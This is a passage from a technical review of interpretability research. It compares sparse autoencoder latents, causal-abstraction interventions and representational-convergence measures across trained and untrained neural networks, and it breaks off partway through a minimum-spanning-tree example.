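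The last column of the table is based on the *entropy* of a latent's activation across tokens, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each token's share of the activation. A latent that activates on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy increased from layer to layer only in the trained network, which fits the idea that its later layers combine different words into broader categories.

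A latent that activates on a single token can look like a category. One latent in layer 12 of the untrained network activated on "trainers". Llama's description of it began "Nouns denoting people who train others", but the passages that activated it most included one about training simulators and one about running shoes. In a re-randomised network, a latent in layer 28 activated on the fragment "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". By contrast, a latent in layer 8 of the trained network activated on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. The trained network also had single-token latents, including one for "Security" in its first layer.

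### Why random networks have interpretable latents

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that text is already sparse and random layers preserve this sparsity. Each position in a text holds one token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so a vector marking which token is present has only one nonzero entry. To see how a layer could preserve sparsity, suppose z lists the strengths of the features in the input, most of them zero, and the embedding is x = Dz, where D contains the features' directions. Multiplying by a layer's weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed from D to WD, but the strengths z are the same, so an SAE can still recover them. This calculation leaves out the nonlinear steps, but the structure survived in a small example with ReLU.

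The other explanation is that random layers create sparsity. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated inputs from 512 sparse features compressed into 256 numbers, and compared them with random noise of the same mean and variance. SAEs needed much less latent activity to reconstruct the sparse inputs than to reconstruct the noise equally well. After both passed through a random two-layer network, the difference was small. Existing word embeddings and matching noise also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through such a network.

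Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more. Sparsity created by random layers may make latents easier to separate, but for latents to correspond to particular words, the network must also preserve the differences between tokens, as random layers do. Heap and colleagues claim that average interpretability scores are poor evidence that SAEs find more in trained networks, not that SAEs find nothing more there.

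### Randomising the dictionary instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. They mainly used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, and compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- a *frozen decoder*, whose directions stay at their random starting values
- a *soft-frozen decoder*, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values
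- a *frozen encoder*, whose random weights determine what activates each latent, apart from a threshold that training can adjust.

The best baselines came close to fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The editing test changes latents so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still outputs French as its language.

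No single baseline did this well on everything, though. These are the results for one SAE design, averaged over three runs:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Guessing scores 0.5 in the probing column. The editing column averages two parts, one for changing the target fact and one for leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should also score about 0.5. One baseline SAE for a Llama model explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485 on editing. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore a weak result. In a later layer of Gemma, even fully trained SAEs scored only about 0.51, so the small gaps there are not informative.

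Training can also align the soft-frozen decoder's directions with features much more closely than chance would. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can turn until its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6, while keeping a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.02. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity with the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity with the feature from 0.6 to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637.

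Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines train their encoders normally, so a latent can come to activate on bird names even if its decoder direction is random. The frozen encoder is a better control for these two scores, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Fully trained SAEs also beat the individual baselines more often than a reader would expect from the headline figures. The difference was statistically significant in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing, 20 of 30 for editing, and all 30 for variance explained.

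If an SAE gives similar results on a random network, the results don't depend on what the network learned, whereas similar results from a partly random SAE on a trained network show only that they don't depend on what the *SAE* learned. If Gemma's activations for bird names lie close together, even a random direction may pick out many of them, but the category would still be one that Gemma learned. Korznikov and colleagues therefore give a reason to doubt that a well-scoring dictionary contains the network's own features, but not to doubt that the network learned categories. They describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

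### When the right answer is known

To test whether SAEs find the right features, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. The most common features were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three in a million.

Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the features they found were common. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all the times a feature is active, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without finding the rest. An SAE may similarly miss a category that a language model has learned but rarely uses.

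When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none. This advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where frozen versions of TopK were again close to the fully trained version. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike real ones.

### Board games and a one-layer transformer

Trained networks clearly beat random ones when researchers choose the categories in advance and can't read them from single tokens. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small transformers trained to predict the next move in chess or Othello. The models received only lists of moves, so they had to compute the position of the pieces. A token for a knight's move to f3, for example, doesn't show whether the knight is still there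 ten moves later.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the latents on hundreds of facts such as "there is a knight on f3". *Coverage* is the F1 score of the best single latent for each fact, averaged over all the facts. F1 penalises both false alarms and misses. *Board reconstruction* measures how well the whole board can be recovered from latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a particular fact. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

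| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between the two SAE rows must come from training the network. SAEs can also miss much of what a layer contains. Coverage of 0.48 means many facts had no good latent of their own, although probes could recover nearly all of them.

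Heap and colleagues argue that board games differ from language because useful concepts in a game, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, are not necessarily rare. The choice of test probably matters too, because any pattern that a language model can describe, even a single word, can earn a good interpretability score, whereas only facts about the board count toward coverage.

Bricken and colleagues compared a trained network with a random one on ordinary text. They made the random network by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of a one-layer transformer, which keeps the values but destroys their arrangement. Many latents of the shuffled network responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not describe them sensibly. The trained network had latents for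 Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. One of its three base64 latents responded mainly to strings that encode readable text. The researchers judged the latents by reading examples themselves, but their result agrees with the larger gap that Heap and colleagues found in small models.

### Which measurements separate learned latents from inherited ones?

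Combining interpretability with entropy is a better test for learned categories than interpretability alone. Heap and colleagues plotted the two against each other for individual latents. In the random networks, latents that responded to more tokens, and so had higher entropy, tended to have lower interpretability scores. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, which makes those latents good candidates for learned categories. High entropy alone is not enough, because the noise control had the highest entropy.

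Another test is whether a latent reappears when the SAE is trained again. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the SAEs' random starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing if another SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. For SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, although automatic interpretability scores could still be high.

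Single-token latents are unstable even though the tokens are the same every time, possibly because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and each SAE had only 16,384 latents. Which tokens get a latent may therefore depend on the starting weights.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs undergo something like lazy training, reconstructing activations well while their directions stay near their random starting values. If two unrelated directions both turn towards the same feature, but each keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value, their similarity to each other is typically only about 0.36. That is well below 0.7, so the stable latents in GPT-2 must have moved further from their starting values.

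Removing stable latents damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of stable latents also more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles or broad meanings. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones.

An unstable latent can still reflect real structure in the activations. Any two directions at right angles in a plane describe the whole plane, so two SAEs can find the same plane but use different directions to describe it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different SAEs occupied much the same region of the activation space. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents were still unstable.

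The share of stable latents also depends on the SAE. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of latents had a match in a second SAE when the dictionary had 512 entries, but only 54.5% did with 32,768 entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction error. The comparison between trained and random networks also has to use the same SAE design and size for both to show the effect of training the network.

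A latent's effect on the output is separate evidence, because the SAE is trained without using the network's output weights. Bricken and colleagues had a language model predict which tokens a latent would make more likely, given a description of what activates it. The predictions were right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would score 50%. If a latent for DNA sequences makes further DNA letters more likely, the network must have learned that connection. In a network with shuffled weights, a latent's effect on the output should be unrelated to its description, so the score should fall to about 50%.

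## Do interventions show which distinctions a network uses?

A probe can detect a category that has no effect on the network's output, so only an intervention can show whether the network uses that category. An *interchange intervention* replaces the part of the activation that seems to carry the category with the value that part has for another input. Setting that part to zero instead could create a value that no input produces.

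### Swapping "plural" from one sentence into another

Suppose a language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The cabinets next to the counter" with "are". Suppose also that its activation at the subject noun consists of two numbers, and that the model outputs "are" if their sum is positive. We change the activation for the first sentence, called the *base*, using values from the second, called the *source*.

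| Activation | Numbers | Sum | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base ("key") | (1, −3) | −2 | is |
| Source ("cabinets") | (−1, 3) | 2 | are |
| Base with the source's first number | (−1, −3) | −4 | is |
| Base with the source's second number | (1, 3) | 4 | are |
| Base with the source's sum and its own difference | (3, −1) | 2 | are |

Whether the second number seems to represent "plural" depends on the nouns. If "cabinet" is (−3, 1) and "keys" is (3, −1), swapping a number from "keys" into "cabinet" changes the verb only if it is the first number. Swapping the sum works for both pairs. It also leaves the noun unchanged, since (3, −1) is the activation for "keys". In this model, "plural" is a direction that involves both units.

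Similar swaps work in real models. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) changed the activation at the subject noun in Pythia-1B, and the model then favoured the verb form that fitted the source sentence.

### Causal abstraction

In the verb example, the predicted output is the source's own answer, so copying that answer across would also pass the test. A task with intermediate steps allows a stricter test. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss one such task, the *hierarchical equality task*, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B₁), then whether the second pair does (B₂), and answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

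| Input | B₁ | B₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: circle, circle; square, star | Same | Different | No |
| Source: circle, star; square, square | Different | Same | No |
| Base with the source's B₂ | Same | Same | Yes |

Both inputs give "no" by themselves, but a network that follows this algorithm should say "yes" after the swap.

*Causal abstraction* generalises this test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables correspond to parts of the network's activations, and swapping a variable in the algorithm always gives the same output as swapping the corresponding part in the network. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the percentage of swaps for which the outputs agree.

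*Distributed alignment search* looks for the parts that correspond to each variable. It uses an invertible function φ, called the alignment map, to convert an activation h into new coordinates. The researcher decides how many coordinates to assign to a variable, takes those coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and converts the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(source's coordinates for the variable, base's other coordinates).

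The network then runs its remaining layers on h′. Gradient descent adjusts φ, but not the network, until the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The researcher then measures accuracy on new swaps. In the original method, φ is a rotation. A rotation by 45 degrees would solve the verb example, because it turns the sum and the difference into separate coordinates.

In earlier work, Geiger and other colleagues applied the method to a small network trained on hierarchical equality. No sets of individual units corresponded to B₁ and B₂, but the method found both by rotating a layer. However, the search is a form of training, like fitting a probe, so the map may create the structure it appears to find.

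### Any network can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs have different activations in every layer.
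- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof in effect uses φ as a lookup table. Since no two inputs share an activation, φ can give every input a unique value in every coordinate, so any one coordinate identifies the whole input. After a swap, the coordinates identify both the base and the source. If no ordinary input produces this mixture, φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused activation, including one that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. There are enough such activations because uncountably many lead to each answer, and there are only countably many mixtures.

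Geiger and colleagues compare this result to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system runs almost any program if there are no limits on how the system's states are matched to the program's.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent can find the map. Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm for hierarchical equality that stores the exact identity of the first object. With 1,000 training examples, the map fitted over 99% of them. With 1.28 million, it never fitted more than 55%, which is little better than guessing.

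### Random networks can pass the test

Untrained networks don't meet the last condition of the theorem, but Sutter and colleagues found that they can still score highly. The researchers used invertible neural networks of various sizes as nonlinear maps. On hierarchical equality, the best of five runs with the most complex map scored over 80% on untrained networks, where guessing would score about 50%.

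Nonlinear maps also removed a difference between the layers of *trained* networks. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that B₁ and B₂ were harder to separate there. With nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in a network a variable is.

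The researchers also tested Pythia models on *indirect object identification*. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable that records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With nonlinear maps, the accuracy was 100% for untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models could not do the task even after full training.

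The largest of these models began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The complexity of the map needed to match the algorithm changed over the same period.

| Alignment map | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, even before training |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | Similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
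| Linear | Close to perfect only at the end of training |

The complexity of the simplest map that works therefore measures what training contributes, much as description length does for probes. An untrained model has the information needed to tell the two kinds of sentence apart, but the map has to do most of the computation, whereas after training a rotation is nearly enough.

The measure doesn't improve steadily, though. Sutter and colleagues suggest that it dips because the model is mostly predicting common tokens at that point and ignoring the context, which fits Ge and colleagues' finding that Pythia models learn token frequencies first. A search can also fail for reasons unrelated to the network. For one of five other copies of the model, even a nonlinear map did not reach a high accuracy, although that copy had learned the task, probably because the map had trained poorly.

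### Are linear maps safe?

One response is to allow only linear maps. This restores much of the contrast in the Pythia experiment, where the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance. But their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's performance, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but say they can't formally justify the preference.

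Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that linear maps can also find variables that a trained model doesn't use. They tested Pythia-1B for a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs.

To see how such a test can succeed, suppose an activation encodes gender as g (−1 for "man", 1 for "woman") and grammatical number as n (−1 for singular, 1 for plural). The model ignores g and writes "are" if n is positive and "is" otherwise, so it writes "is" after both "the man" and "the woman". Suppose also that the map uses the coordinates u = g and v = n − 2g.

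1. For "man", u = −1 and v = 1.
2. Replacing u with the value for "woman" gives u = 1 and v = 1.
3. Converting back gives g = 1 and n = v + 2u = 3, so the model writes "are".

Gender seems to control the verb only because the map has tied n to g. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. A rotation can't stretch the difference between "man" and "woman", so in this example it could raise n to 0 at most. In Pythia-1B, adding a linear map of two coordinates to a rotation was enough to make the subject's gender strongly affect the verb. A rotation alone had a weaker and less consistent effect. The researchers also proved that rotations can produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

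A parasite feature can also fit a plausible hypothesis, not just an implausible one like the gender rule. Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right, and researchers had proposed that it uses a variable for carrying the one. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry and gives 91. If the model uses such a variable, replacing its value with "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Such a variable could not be found with rotations alone, but it could be found with a rotation and the extra two-coordinate map.

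Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed those two dimensions from the activations. The model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with an average of 99.12% (± 0.13) after they removed two random dimensions, so it hardly needed the supposed carry variable, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Within the two dimensions, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For real grammatical number agreement in Pythia-1B, one direction could do both.

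The theorem behind these experiments requires one direction that clearly separates the inputs and another that controls the output. The experiments used trained models, but the theorem doesn't require training. Random layers can provide a separating direction for many categories, so an untrained network might also have parasite features. A tighter limit on the map would reduce this risk. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations using linear maps that can't make any vector longer, which would exclude the map in the gender example.

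### Testing on new inputs

Another response is to require the map to work on new inputs. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but the names in them were not. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new names, they found none that worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, nonlinear maps were still perfect and linear maps did reasonably well.

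This is the clearest contrast between trained and untrained networks in these experiments, though it comes from one task and one model size. In an untrained model, a map that has memorised how to handle "Juana" and "Kristi" does not work on other names, just as a probe that has memorised its training words does not work on new ones.

But new inputs don't always restore the contrast. In the hierarchical equality experiment, each object was a random list of four numbers, so almost every test input was new, yet the maps still reached over 80% on untrained networks. This is probably because a nonlinear map can learn to compare any two lists by itself. The test inputs therefore have to differ from the training inputs in a way that the map can't handle without the network.

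Geiger and colleagues also emphasise new inputs in their reply to Sutter and colleagues. They accept that even a very complicated map shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because it lets a researcher control the output. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. For example, a child who uses the general algorithm to solve the equality task with shapes and faces should also solve it with arrows pointing up and down. If she can't, her method represents sameness only for some kinds of object. As evidence that this approach can work, they cite Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to help predict how models would behave on variants of a task.

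### What counts as a representation?

A theory of representation might justify limiting the maps. Geiger and colleagues treat a part of a system as representing a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the part can misrepresent the property.

An untrained Pythia model meets the first criterion, since Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly give different inputs different activations. The model fails the second criterion because it can't perform the task. The second criterion therefore separates trained from untrained networks, but only through a difference already visible in the models' answers. It also doesn't help choose between algorithms for a network that does perform the task, which is the case the theorem covers.

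Geiger and colleagues therefore add that the parts matched to the variables should be "native to how the system works". They don't offer a general test for this, and they expect the right restrictions to vary between systems and tasks.

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, describe a related danger. In their example, Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that an intervention on B will leave A unchanged. When Omar tries this and A changes, she replies that he must have intervened on A as well. No result can prove her wrong, because she counts an experiment as an intervention on B alone only if A stays unchanged. Jørgensen et al. prove that if researchers decide in this way what counts as an intervention, every causal model that fits the data collected without intervening will also pass the interventional test.

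Alignment search carries a similar risk, because it selects swaps that produce the predicted output. Fixing the map before testing it on new kinds of input makes it a real possibility that the prediction will fail. Repeating the whole search on untrained copies of the network would show how accurate the search can be without learned structure.

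## Do different networks arrive at the same categories?

If dozens of networks with different architectures and training data all separate animals from tools, the distinction is unlikely to be a quirk of one network and may well come from the data, or from the world the data describe. But networks may also agree because many have similar architectures, and even untrained networks represent similar images similarly. Agreement between trained networks therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, as a probe's accuracy does.

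### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph of a dog on a lawn and the caption "a dog on a lawn" are like two shadows of the same event. A network may have to model what produced the data in order to model either kind well.

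Huh and colleagues mainly argue that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks at once than for a single task, so networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ. They also expect larger networks to come closer to the best representation, and training to favour simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world, where a network learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. The dot product of two representations comes to match how much more often than chance the two observations occur together, much as in word2vec. If each event has exactly one photograph and one description, these frequencies are the same for photographs as for descriptions, so an image network and a language network end up with the same similarities. To test this on real data, they counted how often two colours occur within four pixels of each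 other in photographs. The resulting colour map roughly matched maps made from language models' representations of colour words.

The proof does not hold if one kind of data contains information that the other lacks. For example, a photograph cannot easily convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech." Consistent with this, more detailed captions made language models match image models more closely.

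Huh and colleagues measure agreement between two networks by finding each input's ten nearest neighbours in both and calculating the average fraction in common. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more of 19 test tasks also agreed more with one another. However, 60 of the 78 were ResNets that differed mainly in their training images. Only one of the 78 was untrained, so the comparison can't show how much untrained networks agree with one another.

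Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the highest agreement score was only 0.16 out of 1. The researchers leave open whether this score reflects weak agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

A score of 0.16 could reflect good agreement about categories. Suppose 1,000 photographs show ten kinds of thing, 100 of each. Two networks both group them perfectly by kind, but arrange the photographs within each kind in unrelated ways. Each photograph's ten nearest neighbours then come from the same 99 candidates in both networks, so the networks share 10/99 of them on average and score about 0.10, despite agreeing completely about the categories. Two entirely unrelated networks would share 10/999, or about 0.01.

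A high score doesn't show which categories two networks share, because networks that both group photographs by colour could give each photograph the same neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging to, and that the result depends on the test data as well as the models.

### What image networks have in common

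Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked at the content of what networks share. They took 162 image models, all but one of them trained, and 22,248 photographs, twelve for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each network, they made a table of how similar its representations of every two photographs were, using the last layer before the output. They then described each table with 50 *dimensions*. Every photograph i has a strength w on each dimension, and the similarity of photographs i and j is approximately

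wᵢ₁wⱼ₁ + wᵢ₂wⱼ₂ + … + wᵢ₅₀wⱼ₅₀.

The strengths can't be negative, so a dimension can only add to the similarity between two photographs. If two photographs of dogs have strengths of 0.8 and 0.9 on one dimension, it adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to their similarity. A dimension therefore tends to pick out a group of photographs, such as animals or round objects.

To test whether a dimension recurs across networks, Mahner and colleagues paired the 50 dimensions of one network one to one with the 50 of another, choosing the pairing with the best overall match. The match between two dimensions is the squared cosine between their lists of 22,248 strengths, rescaled so that the typical match is zero when the photographs are shuffled. A dimension's *universality* is its average match across all the other networks. Universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, so even the most widely shared dimensions recur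 only imperfectly. For comparison, the median match was 0.84 when they repeated the decomposition on the same network from different random starting points.

Mahner and colleagues asked people to look at the 64 photographs with the highest strengths on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. The majority of raters saw no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% showed a common object or concept, with or without a common appearance. The individual labels are noisy, since two random halves of the raters chose the same majority label only 57% of the time. But a check without raters gave a similar result. The better the researchers could predict a dimension from WordNet, the more universal it tended to be (a correlation of 0.68). How well they could predict it from the first layer of an untrained ResNet-50 was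 unrelated to its universality.

The strengths of the most shared dimensions also depended mainly on the kind of object shown. About 78% of the variation in their strengths was between kinds, such as dogs and hammers, and the rest was between photographs of the same kind. For the least shared dimensions, only about 29% was between kinds.

However, the shared dimensions are not more important within a network. Removing a widely shared dimension damaged the reconstruction of the similarity table about as much as removing one that hardly any other network had. Networks can therefore share many conceptual groupings while much of each network's geometry is particular to that network.

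These results support only part of the Platonic hypothesis. Universality was not reliably related to a network's size, or to its ImageNet accuracy among the 101 networks whose accuracy was known. Probably few of those 101 were as weak as the worst of Huh and colleagues' models, which may have hidden a trend. Training did make some difference. An AlexNet trained only on faces had an average universality of 0.056, compared with 0.106 for one trained on ImageNet. Among 23 ResNets trained for different visual tasks, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions.

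### Untrained networks agree with one another too

Mahner and colleagues then repeated the analysis with untrained versions of all 79 architectures in their collection, with the 50 main patterns of variation in the raw pixels, and with random noise.

| Comparison | Average universality |
|---|---|
| Trained networks with one another | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks with one another | 0.223 |
| Untrained networks with trained ones | 0.047 |
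| Pixel patterns with trained networks | 0.031 |
| Random noise with trained networks | 0.030 |

Noise scores slightly above zero because some chance matches exceed the threshold and the rest count as zero instead of as negative numbers.

The second row shows that agreement between networks can be just as high without any training, so the first row alone is not enough to conclude that training leads networks to the same dimensions. This is expected because wide random layers all preserve the order of similarities in the input, and convolution and pooling add inductive biases that don't depend on learning.

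The agreement score between untrained and trained networks is 0.047, barely above the score for noise. If trained networks had kept the dimensions that untrained networks share, this score would be high, like the scores within each set. Training therefore seems to replace one set of common dimensions with another, and the agreement among trained networks is mostly not left over from before training. For example, if every untrained network grouped the photographs by brightness and every trained one grouped them by kind of object, agreement would be high within each set and low between the sets.

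Untrained networks could still contain the object categories despite the low score, because universality measures whether a *single* dimension in one network matches a single dimension in another. If "animal" is spread over ten of an untrained network's dimensions, none of them will match well, but a linear probe could still combine them. The small difference between 0.223 and 0.196 means little, because the two averages come from different collections of networks.

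Agreement between trained networks isn't a sign of conceptual content either. Early layers had an average universality of 0.377, almost twice that of the last layer before the output, but raters saw a purely conceptual pattern in only 3% of those early layers' dimensions.

The two kinds of agreement also relate differently to brain activity. Mahner and colleagues used each network's 50 dimensions to predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques shown the same photographs. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.355 for trained networks and 0.162 for untrained ones. Trained networks with more universal dimensions predicted the activity better, with a correlation of 0.74 between universality and prediction accuracy. Among untrained networks, the two were almost unrelated (0.06), although those with more universal dimensions did better predict which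 objects people find similar.

Untrained language models can agree more than trained ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured this with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares two networks' whole tables of similarities and has a maximum of 1. The paper reports a CKA of 0.864 for models with random weights and 0.612 for trained models, and concludes that learning makes the representations differ. Untrained models presumably agree because texts that share many tokens have similar representations in each of them. As with the image networks, the two scores alone don't show whether the trained models agree on the same similarities as the untrained ones.

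### Why larger networks can seem more alike

CKA can also be high for two unrelated representations. Gröger and colleagues attribute this to the number of inputs, n, and the network's *width*, d, which is the number of values in each representation.

The table of similarities includes each input's similarity to itself. When d is large, the representations of unrelated inputs are nearly at right angles, so these self-similarities dominate the table. Two such tables look alike because both have large values on the diagonal, even if they disagree about everything else. If every value is independent random noise with the same variance, the expected CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that gives:

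| Width of both networks | Expected CKA of unrelated representations |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 |

Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the bias is usually smaller than this, but it still tends to grow with width. Counting shared neighbours largely avoids the problem, because two unrelated networks given the same n inputs share on average k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours, whatever their width. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

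Depth causes a different bias. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. The more pairs they compare, the higher that score will be by chance. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

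*Null calibration* corrects both biases by measuring them directly. In the comparison of pictures and captions, for example, the researcher shuffles which caption belongs to which picture, in the same way for every layer, and searches for the best pair of layers again. After a few hundred shuffles, the researcher finds the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed. If s is the real score and the maximum is 1, the calibrated score is

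(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. Suppose two small networks have a CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.20, while two large ones have a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.125 and 0.09, so the large networks are the less similar pair.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to the same kind of data that Huh and colleagues used, with 204 pairs of an image model and a language model. They measured how strongly each score rose with the language model's ability, before and after calibration. One of the scores, *Procrustes distance*, measures how well one network's representations fit the other's after the best possible rotation.

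| Score | Correlation with ability, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Most of the apparent convergence in the first two scores therefore came from comparing wider and deeper networks, though the correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are still above zero. The trend in shared neighbours remained. Huh and colleagues had already found only a very weak trend with CKA, and they preferred to count neighbours partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

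Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge on which inputs are neighbours. This is a weaker claim than convergence on the distances between inputs, because two networks can have the same neighbours but very different distances.

Null calibration doesn't show that training produced the agreement. Shuffling gives the score for unrelated representations, but the representations of two untrained networks are related because they come from the same inputs. Mahner and colleagues' untrained networks scored 0.223 after a similar calibration. Agreement between pictures and captions is harder for untrained networks, since a picture of a dog and the word "dog" have nothing obvious in common. They could still agree somewhat if, for example, captions containing "stadium" go with pictures that look alike. Testing untrained versions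 of the same 204 pairs would show how much they agree.

### Same neighbours, different distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the contrast between CKA and shared neighbours mixes up two differences. CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on how similar they are, while counting shared neighbours covers only nearby pairs and ignores how near they are. The trend in CKA might therefore have faded because networks differ on distant pairs, or because they differ on the exact degree of similarity.

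To separate these possibilities, You and colleagues needed a score that covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances. They used the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. For 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 links. The score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share, whatever the links' lengths. Here is a made-up example with four photographs, in which each network represents each photograph as a single number.

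| Network | Dog | Cat | Spade | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 30 | 33 |

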